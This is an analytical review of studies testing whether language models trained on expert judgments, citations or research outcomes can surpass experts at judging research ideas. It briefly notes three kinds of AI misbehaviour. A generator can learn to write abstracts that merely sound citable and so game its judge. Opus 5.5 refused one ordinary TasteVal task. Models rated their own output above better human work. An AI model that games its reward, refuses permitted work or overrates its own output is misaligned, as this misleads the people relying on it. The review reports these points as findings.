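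On the first test, Scientific Judge scored 82.7%, only slightly higher than the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did better than GPT-5.4 in mathematics and physics but worse in computer science. A majority vote of three other general-purpose models scored 84.4%, though each model apparently saw each pair in only one order, which is easier. Large models evidently learn much of what predicts citations without special training.

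The results for 2025 support the view that the model can really predict citations. Papers from the last four months of that year appeared after the underlying model was released, so it couldn't have memorized anything about them, and training still raised accuracy on them from 69.6% to 81.4%. However, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the oldest of the 2025 papers had been out for about a year and a half, and very novel papers do worse on early citations than on later ones.

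Training on computer science alone helped in every other field, whereas training on management transferred poorly. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on all fields (81.8% against 81.5%). Differences in method probably contributed to the better transfer, since a comparison within one narrow field needs no knowledge of tier boundaries and gives a model little chance to succeed by recognizing prestigious subjects. Biology was harder, and the gain of 5.6 points there amounts to nine pairs.

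To control for some shortcuts, Tong and colleagues also compared papers linked to the same computer scientist and, separately, papers on very similar topics. Training still produced gains of 8 to 12 points, so famous authors and fashionable fields can't explain all of the improvement.

The review-score test is easier than it looks because it used only papers whose reviewers were relatively confident and in agreement, and of those, only the top and bottom tenth by score. The typical pair differed by about 6 points on a 10-point scale. An accuracy of 88.5% on such pairs is weak evidence of how well the model would handle the close decisions that take up most of a reviewer's time. The measure of online attention includes news stories and social media posts, so a model that predicts it this well may have learned what is popular as much as what is good.

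In one example, the model correctly predicted that a paper on an optimization algorithm would receive more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons included the broad use of such algorithms and how quickly data methods go out of date. Those are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they don't concern whether either method works.

No researchers took these tests, so the results can't establish that Scientific Judge exceeds experts even at predicting citations.

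### Using the judge to train an idea generator

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. The model wrote eight proposals for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025. For each paper, the judge compared all 28 pairs of proposals, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

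Three other language models then compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The larger version won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in the year. Most of this improvement didn't depend on citation data. A version trained with an ordinary language model as its judge still won 73.0% and 70.5%, so learning from citations added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

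Scientific Thinker's ideas won 54.2% of comparisons on average against ideas from three stronger models, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models also graded the comparisons, so each helped judge its own ideas.

The graders predicted which of two papers would receive more citations, as the judge had during training. A generator can learn to write abstracts that sound highly citable, and graders with preferences similar to the judge's will reward them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a language model's ideas scored much lower after researchers carried them out.

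The judge was also trained on finished papers, whose abstracts usually report results. In training, it could favor a paper because its method had worked. A proposal has no results yet, so when the judge evaluates a new idea, it has only a prediction that the method will work.

### What each record captures and distorts

| | Journal tier | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few reviewers and editors, who assess the whole paper | Many later authors, some of whom may know only the abstract |
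| When | Usually before publication | Over years, with early counts favoring familiar work |
| What a model saw | A pitch without results | A title and abstract, usually with results |
| Main distortion | Journals' subjects, and reviewers' shared preferences | Popularity, and the visibility of authors and journals |
| How the researchers limited it | They removed journal names from the pitches | They compared papers from the same field and time |

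Journal tier is closer than citations to the kind of decision that requires research judgment, because reviewers assess a paper before anyone knows how much it will influence later work. Gong and colleagues prefer journal tier partly for this reason. A journal's prestige also brings citations, so citation labels partly reflect the journal's decision anyway. *TastyBench*, a project to measure language models' research taste, also describes citations as probably a flawed proxy.

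In other respects the citation study is better designed. Its matched pairs remove the problem of tier boundaries and much of the problem of topic, and its results carry over to new fields. Citations also come from many people with different purposes, so one person's mistake matters less. But both records contain errors that a whole field shares, so a model that predicts both has not necessarily learned to recognize merit.

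Both records also leave out most of the choices that research judgment involves. Even a "limited" pitch comes from a study that somebody thought worth doing, then completed and published. Researchers discard many more ideas before writing anything, and neither record includes those ideas or the reasons for dropping them. A model trained on finished papers has learned to rank ideas that led to publication, and it may be much worse at recognizing an idea that would have failed.

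## Models tested against researchers' own ratings

Journal tiers and citations record what happened to finished papers. Several research groups have instead asked researchers to rate ideas at the stage when someone must decide whether to pursue them, then checked how well models predict the ratings.

### Scientists rate ideas about their own papers

The largest of these studies is the survey by Bao and colleagues. They used a language model to extract the research question from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Each author received five hypotheses about their question and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test the idea) and probability of being true. Authors also rated their willingness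 to adopt each idea.

Only 6,749 (6%) of the 112,101 scientists invited took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. Those who took part resembled those who did not in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI.

Scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability of being true, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists still preferred ideas resembling their own after adjustment for the quality ratings. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true.

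The preference for familiar ideas may reflect knowledge rather than bias. These authors had usually tested their own hypotheses already, and if the results were favorable, they had good reason to believe similar ones. The survey can't distinguish that knowledge from attachment to one's own ideas.

What a model learns from such ratings depends on which question the scientists answered. Highly cited scientists rated the quality of the ideas about the same as others did but were less willing to adopt them, so only a model trained on willingness to adopt would learn their reluctance. The 26 models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, so the ratings cover few of them, and a model trained on these ratings would have little chance to learn which null results are worth looking for.

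### Prompted judges and a trained judge

Bao and colleagues first had three existing models rate the hypotheses, using the same definitions and scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three qualities. The models scored most hypotheses somewhat above the middle of the scale and rarely used the extremes. A correlation of 0.35 is weak, but two human reviewers of the same paper or grant proposal usually agree no better than that.

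The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as a reward model. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, left out ties, and trained the model to give the preferred idea a higher score, *r*. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other) − λm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between the scientist's two ratings is *m*, and the constant λ sets how much that gap matters. When the gap is large, the model has to separate the two ideas' scores further to get the same loss.

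The table shows how often each judge picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher. Chance is 50%.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
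| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The fourth row is so low partly because the model often gave both ideas about the same score, while the test always ranks one higher. When the model had to choose between the two ideas, it came within 3 to 8 points of the trained biology model. But the prompted judges' choices changed considerably when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because each trained model's score covers one field, while the other scores cover all fields.

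### Why 69% and 61% don't compare

Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61% rate at which conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. They conclude that their models exceed that level of human consistency. The comparison doesn't show that the models predict scientists' ratings better than other scientists would.

The reviewers judged full papers, many of them in computer science, while the scientists judged hypotheses of a few sentences about a question they had studied themselves. The conference figure also involves four reviewers per pair of papers. Different reviewers score the two papers, and the calculation checks whether scores from another two reviewers put the papers in the same order. A harsh reviewer on one paper can reverse that order. The reward model only has to predict how one scientist ordered ideas on the same question, so the scientist's general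 harshness does not affect the order.

The model also received the scientist's own hypotheses as input. Scientists rated ideas close to their own as less novel and more probable, so a model could predict many choices just by checking which idea was closer to those hypotheses. One simple measure that Bao and colleagues tested, an idea's distance from the research question, predicted novelty ratings no better than chance. That doesn't rule out the shortcut, which relies on distance from the scientist's own hypotheses instead.

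A fair comparison would have other biologists rate the same five hypotheses and count how often they agreed with the author. Without those ratings, the results show that models can learn part of what scientists prefer, but not that they agree with the author more often than a typical colleague would.

### Proposals in AI safety

For the TASTE benchmark of Baig and colleagues, ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by the model Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Scoring and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal.

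Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, so partners who had merely talked each other into the same opinion would not raise the measured agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
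| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement was close to chance and did not improve with discussion. It rose to 68% only for researchers who were still strongly confident afterwards. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than 10 points. Agreement did rise for all seven of these researchers, but most of them contributed only a few comparisons.

Averaging the first scores of two discussion partners produced 57% agreement, no better than one confident researcher's 59%. For raters this noisy, averaging in a second person's scores should raise agreement by only about 2 points, which is too little to detect with 44 comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show that discussion achieves something averaging can't.

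The recorded discussions give a better reason to think that talking helps. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify 129 disagreements. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can correct a misreading, while averaging the ratings only reduces its effect. Talking is less likely to settle the two largest causes, which were different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work (23%) and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

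For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Each preferred answer is still one person's opinion, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of them.

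### How far behind are the models?

The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested matched between 41% and 60% of the preferred answers. Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. The small, older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, ahead of Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable. The newest model tested came out in July 2026.

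The gap between 60% and 77% probably exaggerates how far the best model trails an individual researcher, because the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, researchers who were just as confident and saw an equally large difference between two proposals for different questions agreed with others only 59% of the time. That is close to Fable 5's score, though the pairs were not exactly the same. Fable 5 may therefore trail researchers only after they have had a chance to correct each other.

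Part of the models' error also came from one specific mistake. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them to focus on the merits of the idea. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions shown, compared with 76% for other researchers. (It scored 61% on the same pairs with the questions hidden, so 69% may be somewhat lucky.)

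More importantly for the question of imitation, nobody trained these models on the ratings. At most, Baig and colleagues put example ratings in the prompt, which raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, the models often relied on crude rules, such as judging by which techniques a given researcher seemed to like.

Training might help, because the models had useful information that their preferences didn't reflect. Baig and colleagues had five models pick the more novel proposal in each pair. These picks correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences, which followed their judgments of importance instead. In this case, a model would need to learn only how much weight researchers give novelty, not how to recognize it. The finding also complicates the idea that experts generally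 penalize novelty, since these researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models picked as more novel.

### Personal and average judgment

A model could imitate one researcher or the average of many. If researchers' stable preferences differ greatly, a model of the average will predict each of them poorly.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of seven researchers in quantum algorithms from just 15 comparisons each. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and starts with a general rule for combining the scores. It then adjusts the weights for each researcher and can add rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal.

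They tested the system on ten new pairs per researcher. A prediction counted as correct only if the system got it right in both orders of the pair, and pairs the researcher was more confident about were given more weight.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model with the researcher's 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| General rule, with no information about the researcher | 0.680 |
| General rule with adjusted weights | 0.679 |
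| General rule with adjusted weights and personal conditional rules | 0.693 |

Personalization added 0.013 to the score, or about one of the 70 pairs. Nearly all of the score came from the general rule, which Fan and colleagues trained on the verdicts of a panel of language models, not on these researchers' judgments. The panel could also see how the research had turned out, including later citations. When they started from the citation-trained Scientific Judge instead, the personalized system scored 0.644.

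Some individual differences were real, since two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. But 15 comparisons may be too few to learn them.

Gu and colleagues had far more data on their two PhD researchers, but each researcher's own model predicted that person only 2 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the other researcher's model did. The real gap could be smaller, because Gu and colleagues chose the best version of each model on the same 80 research requests they used to report its accuracy. But it could be larger among researchers in general, because these two came from the same lab.

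The two people judged much more like each other than like language models. Reward models trained on the ratings of three language models predicted the PhD researchers' choices only 46% to 67% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the setup, because these reward models also received a literature review, unlike those trained on human ratings. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about substituting a language model's ratings for a researcher's.

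Gu and colleagues also trained a separate idea generator tailored to each of two researchers. The researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance. Neither researcher compared their generator's ideas with those from the other's generator, so the test can't show whether the tailoring mattered.

Differences between fields seem to be a similar size. In biology, Bao and colleagues' field-specific model was 3 to 6 points more accurate than a model trained on all four fields. In medicine, which had less data, the general model was better on two of the three qualities.

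The repeated reviews by separate committees left open whether reviewers disagree because of stable preferences or passing ones. If the main cause were stable preferences that are easy to learn, a model of one researcher should predict that researcher much better than a model of a colleague does. The small gaps in these results suggest that much of the disagreement is either occasion noise or too complicated for current models to learn. Gu and colleagues collected one rating per idea from each person, so their data can't distinguish the two. Either way, a model that pools many researchers' ratings loses little of what current models can learn about each individual.

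### What agreement can't measure

A model scored by agreement with experts loses points whenever it is right and they are wrong. If the experts are right about 75 of 100 pairs of proposals, a model that corrects ten of their mistakes and otherwise copies them is right about 85, but its agreement with them falls from 100% to 90%.

With two options per question, the possible accuracy of a model follows from two numbers: the share of the experts' answers that are right, *e*, and the share that the model matches, *a*. The model is right when it matches a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Its accuracy is highest when its disagreements fall on the experts' mistakes as far as possible, and lowest when they fall on the experts' correct answers. It must therefore lie between

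|a + e − 1| and 1 − |a − e|

The table keeps *e* at 75%, which is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure for research proposals.

| Agreement with experts | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy if disagreements are unrelated to experts' mistakes | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 55% | 85% |
| 77% | 52% | 64% | 98% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model with Fable 5's score on TASTE could in principle be more accurate than the experts, but only if it disagreed with them mostly when they were wrong. Nothing in the results suggests that it does.

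### What agreement can still show

If several people rate the same items, a test of agreement can still show that a model predicts the group better than a single member does, as described earlier for reviewers' scores. When the test uses pairs, the expected differences are small. If two reviewers agree on 61% of pairs, as in the conference data, and scores are normally distributed, the expected rates are as follows.

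| Predictor | Agreement with a new reviewer's preference |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 61% |
| Average of three reviewers | 65% |
| Average of ten reviewers | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of the consensus | 70% |

A perfect model of the consensus would score only 9 points higher than a typical reviewer. If biologists' ratings of hypotheses were as noisy as conference reviews, Bao and colleagues' 69% for novelty would be close to the maximum for such a model. A model that also uses information about the individual rater, as theirs did, could score higher. TASTE has only 92 pairs, too few to distinguish any two rows of this table.

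Disagreement among the raters can also show whether a model has learned the consensus or one person's opinions. A model that follows the consensus should usually reject a preferred answer when most other researchers do. Fable 5 chose the preferred answer on 64% of the 63 pairs where other researchers mostly agreed with that preference, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where they mostly disagreed. If the model were following the consensus, the second figure should have been below 50%, but it is based on only nine matches.

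Some mistakes can be detected without an expert. If a model prefers one of two proposals when it comes first and the other when the order is reversed, at least one of the answers must be wrong or arbitrary. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points, and that models with larger changes tended to score lower.

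Comparing a model's ratings with those researchers give before and after discussion can help distinguish the model's errors from the researchers'. A researcher who misread a proposal may change the rating after talking to a colleague, so a model that matches the revised ratings better than the first ones has probably noticed some of what the researchers initially missed. Baig and colleagues collected both sets of ratings, so their data would allow this comparison. It could detect mistakes that a colleague can point out, but not mistakes that the whole group shares.

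## Tests scored by how the research turned out

A model that copies a mistake shared by a whole field looks right until someone runs the experiment. A few studies have therefore scored models against the results of research. In three of them, people took the same test, and the best models outscored them each time. But none of those models learned only from experts' judgments, so these studies don't yet show that imitating experts is enough to surpass them.

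### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a false version of each of 200 abstracts, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, such as by turning "decreases" into "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair.

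The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, were right 63.4% of the time. Language models averaged 81.4%, and every model beat the human average. Counting only the answers of people who rated themselves most expert on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. The researchers computed how probable the text of each version was according to the model and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, without asking it a question.

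Luo and colleagues checked whether the models did well because they had already read the real abstracts. They looked for text that a model predicts unusually well even though a standard compression program shrinks it poorly, which is a sign of memorization. They found this in the Gettysburg Address but not in the test abstracts. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. The strongest evidence against memorization is that a small model still beat the experts after the researchers trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test abstracts.

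The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods, though perhaps not as a neuroscientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench, which suggests that models can do well on the test by learning which results tend to go with which methods. Relying on those patterns can still be a good way to forecast results.

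The comparison is with a typical expert. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that each participant judged only three of the 100 further cases written by GPT-4. That is far too few to identify the best expert. A panel of experts might have matched the models. If experts who are right 63.4% of the time made independent errors and found all cases equally hard, a majority vote of 11 would be right 82% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure.

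Models and people mostly found different cases hard (the average correlation was 0.15), while different models found nearly the same cases hard (0.75). A model like this could therefore add information to a panel of scientists, but a second would add much less.

None of this is imitation training in the sense used here, because published papers contain the results of experiments. A model that learns to predict their text learns how thousands of experiments came out rather than what scientists expected beforehand.

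### Predicting which AI idea works better

Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easy because the two versions of each abstract differ only in the reported result. In their own test, described earlier, the forecaster reads separate descriptions of two methods and predicts which one performs better. Each pair came from the results of a single paper, so the methods were tested under similar conditions. They were compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them.

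They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 such pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the model's knowledge ended, and the system's paper search returned nothing newer than that date. Accuracy on these pairs was 77% with fine-tuning and 52% without it.

Like Tong and colleagues, Wen and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. They call the lower figure no better than random guessing, but the original model may already have predicted better than chance, and part of the improvement may come from more consistent answers.

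A model could also score well by picking the newer method, because authors usually report that their own new method won. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system either. The researchers also had a language model suggest 289 other features that might influence the system's choices, such as greater specialization. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't, so the system uses such features but doesn't rely on them alone.

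A further test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Each pair compared a new idea with a standard method, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the standard method won. If it usually won, always choosing it would also have scored well.

On average, an expert agreed with the majority of their five-person panel 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each match their majority 68.75% of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more than that, which suggests they shared very little knowledge that a vote could combine, and the majority was right on only 22 of 45 pairs. A model trained on such forecasts would probably have had little to learn from them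 either.

The system that beat them was trained on outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to 8-billion-parameter models, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. These studies show that research outcomes are partly predictable from a description of the idea, at least for methods tested on benchmarks.

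### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished projects came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, which is the best evidence of how well experts' opinions hold up once the work is done. Its 43 projects tested ideas about prompting language models and took an average of 103 hours each. Human experts came up with 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

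| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The larger drop for the AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures, but their lower final scores could be due to chance when each idea is counted once.

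Before the work began, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusion.

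Some of the drop must have another cause, because testing an idea doesn't make it less original, yet the AI ideas lost a full point on novelty. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of everything else, or the full papers may have made the ideas' resemblance to earlier work easier to see.

Reviewers seem to have shared an error in their first ratings, at least for effectiveness. As a group, they expected the AI ideas to work much better than they did, but were about right on average about the human ideas. The first and later ratings were also only weakly correlated for most measures, so a general tendency to overrate AI ideas doesn't fully explain the errors.

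### Choosing experiments with a fixed budget

TasteVal, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests a series of decisions instead of one forecast. The participant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent based on Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports back. Every participant uses the same agent, so the test mostly measures the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time. The participant sees scores on one dataset, but the final score comes from another, hidden dataset.

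The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. For each of the eight tasks, they compared the average of a model's six attempts with the best human attempt, so this part of the design favors the humans.

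The headline measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If the expert finishes 40 hours with a score the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean across attempts and then across tasks, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1.

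This ratio gives little information about a model that is far better or worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result using an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. The conversion adds some uncertainty, which their intervals include.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with the best expert at 1 (95% interval) |
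|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |

Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the best expert attempts, but it is unclear whether the other two are. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the remaining seven gives nearly the same result, 2.25. Its advantage is mostly speed, since its final results were only slightly better than the experts'.

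The experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also depended on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have slowed down too.

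This study can't show how much of the win is due to imitation, because companies train such models on human writing and human preferences, but also on rewards for code that runs and answers that prove correct. Opus 5.5 also got feedback during the test. It proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and saw nearly all the results, so it could correct a poor first judgment within hours.

### Choosing among a model's own proposals

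Two other recent studies examine how models choose experiments, without comparing them to humans. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an automated research agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model picked the one to run. The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. When programs were picked at random instead, the agent's average score was 0.684, where 1 is the best published result.

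Choosing by reading the candidates and earlier results raised the average to 0.711. Running small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. A hypothetical chooser that could try all 15 candidates without using any time or compute, and keep the one with the best validation score, would have reached 0.748. Reading achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and pilots about 70%. With either method, the agent matched in about 15 hours what it had previously achieved in 24.

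Foster and colleagues used the same ordinary language model to write the candidates and to choose among them, without training it on expert judgments or anything else. The comparison with random choice shows that such a model has some useful judgment about experiments, but it doesn't show how that judgment compares with a researcher's. The further gain from pilots comes from the new evidence they provide.

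*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Six models each read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, estimated the probability that each would pass a preset threshold, and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, which avoids the usual problem of not knowing what rejected proposals would have shown.

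Three language models that saw the results picked the most valuable experiment in each set of five. The first choice of the model that proposed the experiments matched theirs 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to 15).

The forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The proposers scored 0.192, and a forecast based only on how often experiments passed scored 0.240. Averaging the forecasts of six models that had read only the paper and the proposals gave 0.179, which matched the best of the six without anyone needing to know which model that was.

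An experiment that is likely to succeed isn't necessarily worth running. The models' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices, so the models tended to favor experiments that were likely to succeed. Luo and colleagues note that a result a model predicts with high confidence might be only an incremental advance. A researcher with good judgment sometimes runs the experiment whose outcome is hardest to predict.

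### Work without a score to aim at

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

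Models can outdo the best experts on TasteVal but fall short here. The scoring methods differ, since Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand and may undervalue a good but unfamiliar approach. I doubt that explains much of the gap, because the two studies describe similar weaknesses.

TasteVal supplies the problem and a number that measures progress. Epoch AI's tasks leave more to the worker, who has to decide what matters among many results.

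### What the models had learned from

| Test | What the model learned from | Yardstick | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench (Luo and colleagues) | Published text, including results | Published result | Typical expert |
| Pairs of AI ideas (Wen and colleagues) | Published text, then 6,000 outcomes | Benchmark results | Panel of five, and best expert per topic |
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | A mixture that the study can't separate, plus feedback during the test | Measured performance | Best of at least two experts |
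| Choice of programs (Foster and colleagues) | No added training | Measured performance | None |
| rTaste (Kanke) | No added training | Whether the experiment passed, and opinions of other models | None |

The second column matters because a model trained on outcomes may beat a panel by correcting an error that all the experts share, which it couldn't learn to do from their opinions alone. Such a win is real, but a developer with only reviews and ratings can't count on repeating it.

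### An experiment that would settle the question

In the missing experiment, researchers would ask many experts to predict which of two ideas will work better, before anyone knows the answer. They would train a model on those predictions alone. Once the results of new pairs of ideas were known, they would score the model, the best expert and the experts' pooled predictions on those same pairs.

Any capable language model has already been trained on many research results, which complicates these tests. Comparing three versions of the same model would help separate that knowledge from what the experts' predictions add.

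| Version | Further training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | What the model already knows |
| Imitator | Experts' predictions only | What their predictions add |
| Outcome-trained | Actual results | How much better training on results would do |

If the original model also beats the panel, imitation doesn't explain the imitator's success. Even a gain over the original could come from learning the format of the task, so a fourth version trained on randomly shuffled predictions would be a useful control. The researchers would also have to choose every setting, including the temperature, by how well the model predicts held-out experts, because choosing the settings that score best on actual results would tune the model on the outcomes.

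Wen and colleagues' experts judged about nine pairs each, too few to tell skill from luck. A fair comparison with the best expert would choose that person using one set of pairs and score them on another.

The test would also have to be much larger. If the model and the panel disagree on 30% of pairs and the model's true advantage is 5 percentage points, the test needs about 940 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. With 45 pairs, the advantage would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection. At nine minutes per prediction, five experts per pair would need roughly 700 hours for the test alone, plus time for the training predictions. By comparison, carrying out the 43 projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* took about 4,400 hours.

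Among studies of research, Wen and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts. They scored a model, a panel and the best experts on the same outcomes, but they trained the model on 6,000 outcome labels. Training it on experts' predictions instead would provide most of the missing test. TASTE has expert ratings but no outcomes. The studies of pooled forecasts of experiments have both, but cover too few questions to train a language model.

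Goldberg's 1970 study of clinicians was nearly this experiment, though it didn't involve judging research. His typical model beat the typical clinician but not the panel or the best clinician. His equations used only 11 test scores, so a language model that reads whole proposals might do better or worse.

Kanke has released the 415 experiments with their forecasts and outcomes. Asking human researchers to forecast the outcomes without seeing them would be an inexpensive first step. It would provide the human comparison that rTaste lacks, even if 415 experiments are too few for both training and testing.

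### Questions that take years

These tests work best where results come quickly, so they are poorly suited to judging decisions such as whether to spend ten years on a theory of memory. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under 10 minutes, and Kanke's agents had at most 45 minutes to implement an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify and leave out the choice of which problem to work on.

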